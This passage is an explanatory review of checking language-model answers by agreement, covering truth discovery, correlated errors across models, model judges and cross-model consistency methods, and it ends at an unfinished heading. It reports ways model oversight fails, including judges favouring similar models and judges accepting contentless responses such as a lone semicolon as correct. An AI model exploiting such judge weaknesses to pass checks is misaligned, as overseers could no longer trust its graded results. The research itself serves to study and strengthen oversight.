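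In their example, five programs read Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, and four extracted the claim that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the Chief Justice who swore him in. Treating the programs as independent gives this false claim a 62% chance of being correct. Three of the four use similar extraction patterns. Allowing for their overlap lowers the probability to 37%, so the method rejects the claim.

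The method measures overlap separately for true and false claims. Suppose three models each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. How much three acceptances raise the odds depends on how much the models overlap on true claims and on false ones.

| How the three models overlap | All accept a true claim | All accept a false claim | Odds multiplied by | Chance the claim is true, from even odds |
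|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all beyond chance | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 | 98.5% |
| They accept the same claims, true and false | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| They accept the same true claims but err independently | 80% | 0.8% | 100 | 99.0% |
| They make the same errors but accept true claims independently | 51.2% | 20% | 2.56 | 71.9% |

In the last row, unanimous approval from three models is weaker evidence that a claim is true than approval from one, because the models seldom all accept the same true claim but always accept the same false ones. In the third row, overlap makes agreement stronger evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Copy detection can mistake this overlap for copying and give less weight to votes that deserve more.

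Sources can also overlap less than chance would predict, which Pochampally and colleagues call negative correlation. For example, one program may read the summary box on a Wikipedia page while another reads the main text. They will rarely extract the same fact, so the absence of a fact from one program's output is little reason to doubt that fact. A panel of a medical model and a legal model might behave similarly if each declined to answer outside its field. Requiring both to accept a claim would then discard many true claims.

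This flexibility requires labelled data to estimate how often each combination of sources accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones. The number of combinations roughly doubles with every source added, so five sources require 62 estimates and twenty require more than two million. The researchers therefore developed approximations. For the bookshops, they grouped related sources and treated the groups as independent.

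Allowing for correlation between sources raised the F-measure by an average of 5.2% across three datasets, compared with the researchers' own method that assumes independence. The F-measure combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that the method accepts. The ranking of claims from most to least probable improved more, by 10.3% on the researchers' measure of precision and recall. These figures probably overstate the gains, because the researchers calculated the sources' accuracy and overlap from the same labelled claims they used to score the results. The restaurant dataset had only 93 labelled claims, 25 of them false, and the labels came from majority votes among ten crowd workers.

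Six of the seven restaurant sources had strongly correlated errors, but only four were strongly correlated on true claims. Among the bookshops, the groups that shared true claims contained mostly different shops from the groups that shared false ones. A single correlation figure for each pair of sources would not show this difference. On the book data, 97% of the author claims that the older copy-detection method accepted were correct, but it found only 82% of the correct ones. Pochampally and colleagues say it missed the rest partly because it reduces votes for true claims as well as false ones.

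### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If models' errors are independent, a developer can estimate the models' accuracy without labels. On questions with two options, a model's margin over guessing is twice its accuracy minus one. A model that is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8, and one that guesses has a margin of zero. For two models with independent errors, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their margins.

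Two models give one equation with two unknown margins. Adding a third model gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products of their margins are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives 0.64, which is the square of the first model's margin, so its margin is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give an accuracy of 80% for the second model and 70% for the third.

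The same agreement rates would arise if the models were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because the product of two negative margins is also positive. The calculation must therefore also assume that the models do better than chance.

A fourth model allows a partial test of independence. There are now six agreement rates and only four unknown margins, so the rates can be inconsistent with independence. If two of the four models share errors that the others don't, they agree with each other more often than their agreement with the other two would predict. But the test can miss an error that all the models share.

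This happens in the earlier example, where each model gets 95% of the straightforward questions right but only 20% of the misleading ones, which make up a fifth of the total. Any two models agree on 86% of all questions, which the formula converts into an accuracy of 92.4%, although the real accuracy is 80%. Every pair has the same agreement rate, so the six rates are perfectly consistent and don't reveal the error.

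A better formula could not fix this. Suppose a second set replaced the misleading questions with difficult ones to which the popular answer is correct. Each model would get 95% of the straightforward questions and 80% of the difficult ones right, or 92% overall. The answers to the misleading questions in the first set and the difficult ones in the second both split four to one. The two sets therefore produce the same patterns of answers, for any number of models and questions, and differ only in which answers are correct.

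Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two different descriptions of the world predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct. Any method that infers the truth from answers alone must add an assumption, and its estimate can be no more trustworthy than that assumption. For example, a method might assume that the popular answer is usually right even on hard questions, or that a shared bias affects only some models.

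### Hidden factors shared by model judges

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied this kind of reasoning to language models that judge other models' output. They combined the verdicts of panels of 11 to 20 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the results with reference labels, mostly from people. They also tested a classical truth discovery method, Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. On six datasets with two possible verdicts, it beat majority voting on three and lost on three. It scored 70.5% on a set of summaries, where voting scored 60.0%, but only about 55% on two sets of preferences between chatbot responses, where voting scored about 70%.

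CARE tries to separate the quality of a response from other features that influence many judges, such as length. If several judges favour long answers, they will all give a long answer a higher score, even when it is poor. CARE treats each judge's score as the result of a hidden quality factor, one or more hidden biases, and direct links between particular judges.

One version, CARE-SVD, measures how each pair of judges' scores is related after accounting for the other judges. It splits these relationships into direct links between a few pairs and broader patterns that a small number of hidden factors can explain. It then treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. The other version, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between groups and measures how the three groups' scores vary together. This can separate factors that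 look the same in pairwise comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by adding two artificial judges, sensitive to length and keywords, to a panel of ten models and two people. CARE-SVD's strongest factor put the most weight on the more capable models and substantial weight on both people. The next factor put the most weight on one artificial judge, then on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, and very little on the people. The Gemma model's scores apparently depended heavily on length.

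CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline improvement of 26.8% comes from one dataset and is relative to taking the most common score. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, CARE-SVD reduced error by about 3% to 25%. A version of CARE was the most accurate on five of the six datasets with two possible verdicts. But CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three of them, so a user would have to know which version to choose. CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six.

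CARE-Tensor also reduced shared errors in a test where researchers gave judges a correct reference answer and a response with no useful content, such as a lone semicolon or the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of these responses as correct, depending on the type. CARE-Tensor accepted no responses of two types, including the semicolon, but still accepted 37% to 50% of the other four.

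These gains depend on assumptions about the hidden factors. In CARE-SVD, pairwise relationships alone cannot distinguish "quality" and "length" from two mixtures of them, so the theory assumes that the factors affect the judges in unrelated patterns and with different strengths. Even under these assumptions, the scores don't identify which factor is quality. CARE-SVD chooses the strongest factor, which did at least as well as any other the researchers could recover on all six scoring datasets. The researchers also suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor. The method can combine scores without labels, but the researchers used a labelled 15% of each dataset to choose its settings.

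In a simulation where most scores depended only on a bias, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the bias grew, because quality was no longer the strongest factor. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of the judges and used a small validation set to identify which factor was quality.

Factual questions may be harder still. A preference for length leaves a pattern across a whole dataset, whereas a misconception may affect only one or two questions. If models tend to repeat the most common claim in their training text, that tendency will probably be the strongest factor they share, and on most questions that claim will be true. A few human-checked answers could help separate this tendency from the truth, but only if they include questions where the common claim is wrong.

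## How often language models make the same mistake

Voting and truth discovery both work badly when sources share errors, and language models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models by how often they give the same wrong answer to questions both get wrong.

The answers came from two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, covers mostly open models, and its questions usually have ten options. The other, Stanford University's HELM, includes proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, and its questions have four options.

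| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Mean agreement when both wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

On HELM, then, a consistency check would flag only 40% of the questions that two models both miss.

Some pairs agreed much more often than average. Two Llama models from Meta, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, and they both missed about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement that close suggests a common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records more than it suggests separate training.

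In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these pairings by hand and measured how far each model's ratings differed from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is less reliable than the others because any quirk in the human ratings looks like an error that all the models share.

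The researchers also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview, though some of those applicants may not have suited any of the jobs.

### Which models share the most errors

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how each feature of a pair of models affects how often they agree when both are wrong, holding the other features fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added 2.2 points, and the models' architectures were often unknown.

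Agreement was also 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Good models from different companies therefore tend to share more of their wrong answers than mediocre ones do. Company and accuracy only roughly predict how similar two models' errors are, since the regression explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

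Shared errors also distort scores when one model marks another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. A model then gains a point whenever it repeats one of the judge's mistakes and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%. If both give the same wrong answer on 10.8% of questions, and the weaker model alone is right on 2%, the weaker model scores 68.8%. A perfect model would score 80%. In the real data, judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, often most for models from their own developer, and marked down stronger ones.

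*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when judges marked free-text answers from their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

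### Whether better models make more similar errors

Goel and colleagues measured resemblance with a score called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

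The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. A simpler measure of similarity, based only on which questions the models got right, also rose with accuracy. Another, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend.

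Models' errors can become more similar even as the total number they share falls. Two models that are each right 60% of the time can both be wrong on at most 40% of questions, and that limit falls to 5% if each is right 95% of the time. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model catches a smaller proportion of them.

Newer models still share errors in tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. The expected figures in this table allow for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters.

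| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Opus, the highest of the three tiers, shared the fewest wrong answers, which runs against the trend. But one different answer would change its figure by 8 points, and Opus was slightly less accurate than Sonnet in this test.

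*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had marked. It compared three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors Jev made with most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated these errors. The rate would probably be lower across all of Jev's errors, because a classifier is most likely to be confidently wrong when the text is misleading or the human label is mistaken.

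*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models it tested, a Claude and a Gemini, and an average of 0.90 among the weaker ones. It scored how far responses deviated on 62 tasks instead of marking them right or wrong, so these figures aren't comparable with ρ, and the 0.12 comes from a single pair. These 2026 tests show that newer models still share errors. None of them repeats Goel and colleagues' comparison across a wide range of ability, so they don't show whether the errors are still becoming more alike.

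### Why models share errors

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is that developers train models on much of the same text. Liu had a panel of four models vote on competition mathematics and science questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, all four gave a reaction's energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units, so it is debatable whether they were wrong. In another, all four left out details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure that the key required. The models had apparently learned the same conventions.

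Text on the web also repeats popular misconceptions, but a correlation can miss their effect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether 15 open models could tell if claims were true. On false claims, the error correlation between models averaged about 0.25. It was 0.24 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit popular misconceptions, and 0.28 on plain statements of fact, such as which of two numbers is larger. The correlation measures only whether errors fall on the same questions within a set, so the lower figure on TruthfulQA doesn't show that misconceptions matter little. If nearly every question in a set is misleading, the models do badly throughout and share many errors, but the correlation can stay low.

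A third possible cause is training on other models' output, which can pass one model's mistakes on to another. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep this from distorting their results, but a developer can train on text from a competitor's model. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues could measure this effect separately.

Similar fine-tuning probably also contributes. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into an instruction-tuned assistant by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was steeper among instruction-tuned models. The base version of one Falcon model had a CAPA score of 0.04 with a Llama model and 0.02 with a Mistral model. For the instruction-tuned versions, the scores were 0.17 and 0.16, possibly because the developers used similar examples.

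Goel and colleagues also tested a Falcon model with a different architecture, called Mamba, and concluded that architecture may matter less than training. But the instruction-tuned Mamba model scored only 0.07 with Llama and 0.06 with Mistral, less than half the ordinary Falcon model's scores. A different architecture may therefore help more than they suggest, though one model isn't enough to settle the question.

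### Shared answer habits

Models can also agree because they have similar habits when choosing an answer. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15% of the time, even with the options shuffled, although D was correct a quarter of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found that models lean towards "yes" when asked whether a claim is true, which makes them accept false claims together. It is uncertain how much preferences for certain letters matter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that they were the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill, but this result depended mostly on one very small model.

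The random-string experiment from the first section, by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, separates the models' habits from their knowledge, because no knowledge could help them choose an answer. Five open models each chose one of four letters for 10,000 strings. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model uses each letter. The highest value for any pair was 0.35. If both models in that pair used the four letters equally often, they would have chosen the same one 51% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance.

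A shared preference for one letter cannot explain this, because κ already allows for it. The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in the string. The pattern of agreement was similar whether the models were set to answer with no randomness or with a lot.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the models' agreement on real questions arises this way. A habit that decides a model's answer to a meaningless question may have little influence when the model knows something about the subject. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to built-in biases that the models share, but the models could have acquired those biases from similar training text or fine-tuning. Four of the five models were also closely related to another model in the test, so the highest value may not be typical of unrelated models.

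### What can inflate the figures

Kim and colleagues' chance level assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is rarely true. Suppose there are three wrong options, and every model picks the same one in three-quarters of its errors and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Two models that otherwise err independently would then give the same answer on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the HELM average of 60%. That average therefore doesn't require the models to be alike in any way beyond favoring the same wrong option.

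When only a few models are tested, their agreement can also look stronger than it is. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of 14 models on proverbs in several languages, reports that models tend to choose the same wrong option even in Amharic, where they do little better than guessing. Its score there is just over 0.50, compared with 0.33 for an even spread over three wrong options. But if the score is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone produces a high value. When ten models pick at random among three options, an average of 49% choose the most popular one.

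Mistakes in the answer key can make models' errors look more alike as the models improve, even when their real errors are independent. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have the wrong key, and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that are really right 60% of the time would agree on 35% of the questions marked wrong for both, close to the 33% expected by chance. The figure rises to 46% for two models that are right 80% of the time and to 87% for two that are right 95% of the time.

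Some of the shared mistakes in the real data may come from wrong answer keys. In Ding's test, all four models were marked wrong on six of the 46 questions, and on one of those every model chose D where the key listed B. But wrong keys can't explain all the shared mistakes, because the models' mistakes were also correlated on Gorbett and colleagues' plain statements of fact, which have almost no labelling errors.

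The measured rate of shared errors also depends on the choice of questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that leading models of the time had failed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave five open models 35 of its yes-or-no questions, and the models were right only 10% to 28% of the time. If the earlier models had failed these questions through bad luck, later ones should get about half of them right. The low scores are therefore evidence that different models share errors, but they are little guide to how common such errors are, because the questions were chosen in a way that made shared errors likely.

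### Comparison with people

People share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks. A forecasting error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone, so two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The human range also comes from other research that used different questions.

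Rao and Callison-Burch have human and model ratings of the same texts. In six of their datasets, several people rated each item, so the researchers could compare each person's rating with the average of the others. On five of the six, Jev and the three language models agreed with each other more than the people did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.61 and the people 0.29 for ratings of whole conversations. The exception was essays by language learners, where the models scored 0.38 and the people 0.50.

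On all six datasets, the models agreed with each other more than with the human labels, as shared errors would produce. But the models and the people had read different instructions, and on most of the datasets the models were also stricter on average. Some of the apparent errors may just be a different interpretation of what deserves a high mark.

### Shared errors or hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that much of the apparent resemblance between models comes from the questions. All models tend to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so their results look similar even if nothing else connects them. To account for this, they reanalysed the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, applying a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each answer option. On HELM, most of the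 excess correlation between language models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face it shrank, but the language models still formed clusters, which matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend, because similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions. The two results can both be right, because the two groups measured difficulty differently. Jo and colleagues' method estimates a difficulty for every option, including the wrong ones, so it can attribute two models' identical mistakes to a tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues only compared questions that many models answered correctly with questions that few did.

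Jo and colleagues also acknowledge another possible interpretation of the HELM result. Their method estimates how hard each question is from the language models' own results. If all the models share a blind spot, the method classifies those questions as hard, and the shared errors no longer appear as correlation. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

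A shared error harms a consistency check just as much whether it comes from the models or from the question. In the first section's example of straightforward and misleading questions, an analysis that allowed for difficulty could find no excess correlation, even though the misleading questions made agreement less reliable. The source of the error matters more when choosing a second model. If two models are similar because of their common origins, a developer can replace one with a less similar model, but that won't help with a question to which every available model tends to give the same wrong answer.

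## What flagging disagreement catches and what it misses

A disagreement flag catches a model's mistake only if the second model doesn't make the same one. How often that happens depends on the models' accuracy as well as their error correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the share of questions they both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from the correlation.

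Suppose two models each get 20% of two-option questions wrong. The square root is then 0.16, so both models are wrong on 4% of questions plus 16% times ρ. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both are wrong on 4% of questions. Flagging disagreement then exposes 80% of the first model's mistakes, and agreed answers are right 94.1% of the time, as in the first section. If ρ is 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4% of questions, flagging exposes only 48% of the first model's mistakes, and agreed answers are right 87.1% of the time.

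Correlation also makes the flag go off less often. The models disagree on 32% of questions when ρ is 0 and on 19.2% when it is 0.4. Someone without an answer key could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the models.

The next table keeps the first model at a 20% error rate and varies the second.

| Second model's error rate | ρ | Both wrong | First model's errors flagged | Questions flagged | Agreed answer right |
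|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 32.0% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% | 19.2% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% | 22.4% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 6.8% | 66% | 16.4% | 91.9% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 7.8% | 61% | 34.3% | 88.1% |

Starting from a 20% error rate and a ρ of 0.4, halving the second model's error rate helps more than lowering ρ to 0.3. The weak checker in the last row also exposes more errors than the one in the second row, because its mistakes are mostly on questions the first model gets right. But it flags over a third of the questions, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases the mistake is the checker's.

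Accuracy also limits how many errors the flag can miss, because two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are unrelated, and on 5% if the weaker model shares all of the better one's errors. The error rates alone therefore leave a tenfold range for how often the flag misses an error.

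When questions have more than two options, the flag also catches joint errors where the models choose different wrong answers. On the HELM leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer on an average of 60% of the questions they both missed. At that rate and a ρ of 0.4, the flag exposes 69% of the first model's errors. More checkers can expose more errors, but not those that the whole panel shares. Liu calls the rate of such errors the shared-error floor. In Liu's science test, two of the six unanimous errors were correct answers that the marking program rejected because of their format, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". The other four were real errors, or 2% of the 198 questions.

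### Agreement within one model

Early checks used only one model. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared a model's text with its other responses to the same prompt. They expected that a model that invents a detail would probably invent a different one next time. They tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

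Ding measured how common such repeated errors are. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course used models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to answer competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They drew 50 answers per question in each run, 265,000 in all. For each run, Ding measured how often the answers agreed with each other and checked whether the most common answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two was positive but weak for every model and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

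The table shows the results for the science questions.

| Model | Average share of samples giving the most common answer | Most common answer right | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the weakest sign of a right answer. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and this high agreement raised the chance that its answer was right only from 48% to 52%. Many of the errors also recurred across participants. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran it, though Ding notes that a few of those questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key.

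These models were already old when Ding published the results in July 2026. Ding's follow-up used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the main study included no models trained to reason before answering. A smaller test of newer Claude models, with 48 science questions and ten samples each, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself most, but when at least 80% of its samples agreed, it was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Ding also calculated that stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus would have saved money, using 60% fewer samples without raising the error rate.

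A second model is most useful for catching errors that one model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that call for long answers. Disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on right ones precisely when each model's own samples agreed. The researchers therefore sum two scores: how much one model's samples vary, and how much less those samples resemble other models' answers than they resemble each other. The sum identified wrong answers better than the first score alone.

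### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

Two short answers are easy to compare, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims, and another model's output will word them differently or leave some out. A check on longer text therefore has to split it into pieces, get another model's answer on each, and compare meanings instead of words.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, built a system called Finch-Zk that does this and then corrects the text. Several models answer reworded versions of the original prompt, producing ten answers in the standard set-up. A judge model compares each sentence of the original response with each of the ten answers, and scores it 0 if the answer supports it, 1 if the answer contradicts it and 0.5 if the answer leaves the matter open. Another model rewrites the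 sentences whose weighted average score is too high, then revises the whole response using the ten answers. In the researchers' example, a short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said he earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Finch-Zk flagged that sentence and corrected the university to Brandeis.

The researchers tested Finch-Zk's error detection on 847 responses that people had already checked. When Finch-Zk flagged a response, it contained an error 84% of the time, but the system flagged only 53% of the responses with errors. Its F-measure was 65.1, compared with 62.0 for a version of SelfCheckGPT with similar engineering improvements.

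When all ten samples came from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, Finch-Zk's F-measure fell to 62.0. Most of this drop came from extra false alarms. The share of faulty responses that the system caught hardly changed, falling from 53.2% to 51.8%, and on individual sentences the single-model version caught slightly more errors. So in this test, sampling from other models mainly reduced false alarms. The choice of judge mattered more. With Llama 4 Scout as the judge, the system caught 80.5% of faulty responses and its F-measure rose to 76.3.

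Using other models made a clearer difference to correction. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Finch-Zk raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions. With samples from Claude alone, accuracy didn't improve. Finch-Zk raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 68.2% to 76.8%, but a correction method based on SelfCheckGPT raised it to 75.8%, so most of that gain didn't depend on Finch-Zk's design.

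Some of the paper's larger improvements are harder to interpret. A language model also graded the full responses, including their explanations, against reference explanations. When Llama 4 Maverick rewrote Claude's responses instead of Claude doing so itself, their score on this measure rose from 59.1% to 90.4%, but the share of correct final answers fell by a point. The grader was probably responding to something about the way Llama writes.

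In another test, people preferred the revised response for 42 of 50 general-knowledge questions, but the revisions were 50% longer. Detection and correction together cost about 40 times as much as the original response. Goel, Schwartz and Qi warn that agreement between models may amplify their shared biases, and none of these tests measured how often that happened.

### Grouping answers by meaning

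Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, kept the total number of samples fixed and asked whether it is better to take them all from one model or to divide them among several. They drew 40 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. For multiple-choice questions this meant the same option, and for mathematics an equivalent result. The largest group supplied the answer. The spread across groups, measured by entropy, supplied the warning:

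−Σ P log P

where P is each group's share of the answers. If all 40 answers fall into one group, the entropy is 0 and there is no warning.

Suppose one model always gives the same wrong answer to a question. Forty samples from that model have zero entropy, so the error looks certain. If ten samples come from that model and thirty come from three models that are right, the correct answer wins 30 to 10 and the entropy rises to 0.56. If the other three models share the error, the entropy is 0 again.

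The researchers tested teams drawn from 15 models on 11 sets of questions, comparing each team with its best member and giving both the same number of samples. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% were more accurate than their best member, but by an average of only 1.3%. The teams' entropy was also 1.8% better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains over a typical member were larger, at 3.7% for accuracy and 5.6% for entropy, and this may be the fairer comparison because a user often doesn't know which model is best for a task. All 586 teams came from the same 15 models, so the 92% is much weaker evidence than 586 separate experiments would be.

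Stronger teams gained more reliably than weaker ones, despite the evidence in the previous section that better models make more similar errors. Till and colleagues suggest that a stronger model is also more likely to repeat its own errors, which hurts the single-model check even more. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 fit that explanation. A team can still do worse than one good member if several models give the same wrong answer on an obscure subject and outvote the only one that answers correctly.

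### Measuring a second model's surprise

In the wartime example in the first section, Gorbett and Jana measured how improbable the first model's answer was according to a second model's probabilities. Their score, perplexity, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model gives to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. They also tried a score based on how uncertain the second model was at each point, regardless of which token the first model had chosen.

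The study tested seven small models, with at most 8 billion parameters each, on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, trivia questions with and without a passage to read, and school arithmetic problems. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It covers pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate than the first.

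| Warning sign | Multiple choice | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model says whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First model's ten samples differ in meaning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

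Across all the pairs, surprise scored 0.73 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. But comparing two answers did at least as well on every test, and far better on arithmetic. A wrong solution can probably read smoothly from one step to the next, so the second model's surprise stays low even though it would reach a different total if it solved the problem itself. The main advantage of measuring surprise is therefore that reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one.

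Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right worked barely better than guessing on three of the four tests. A small model can evidently assign a low probability to an answer and still label it correct when asked.

The surprise method failed when both models had the same gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, on trivia questions with a passage, Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Across the trivia questions, a larger gap in ability made the checker more useful, but on the multiple-choice questions, checkers of equal size from a different family did as well as much stronger ones. Surprise can also count against a correct answer with unusual wording, because the score reflects how probable the words are as well as whether the claim is true.

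### When a second model checks no better than the first

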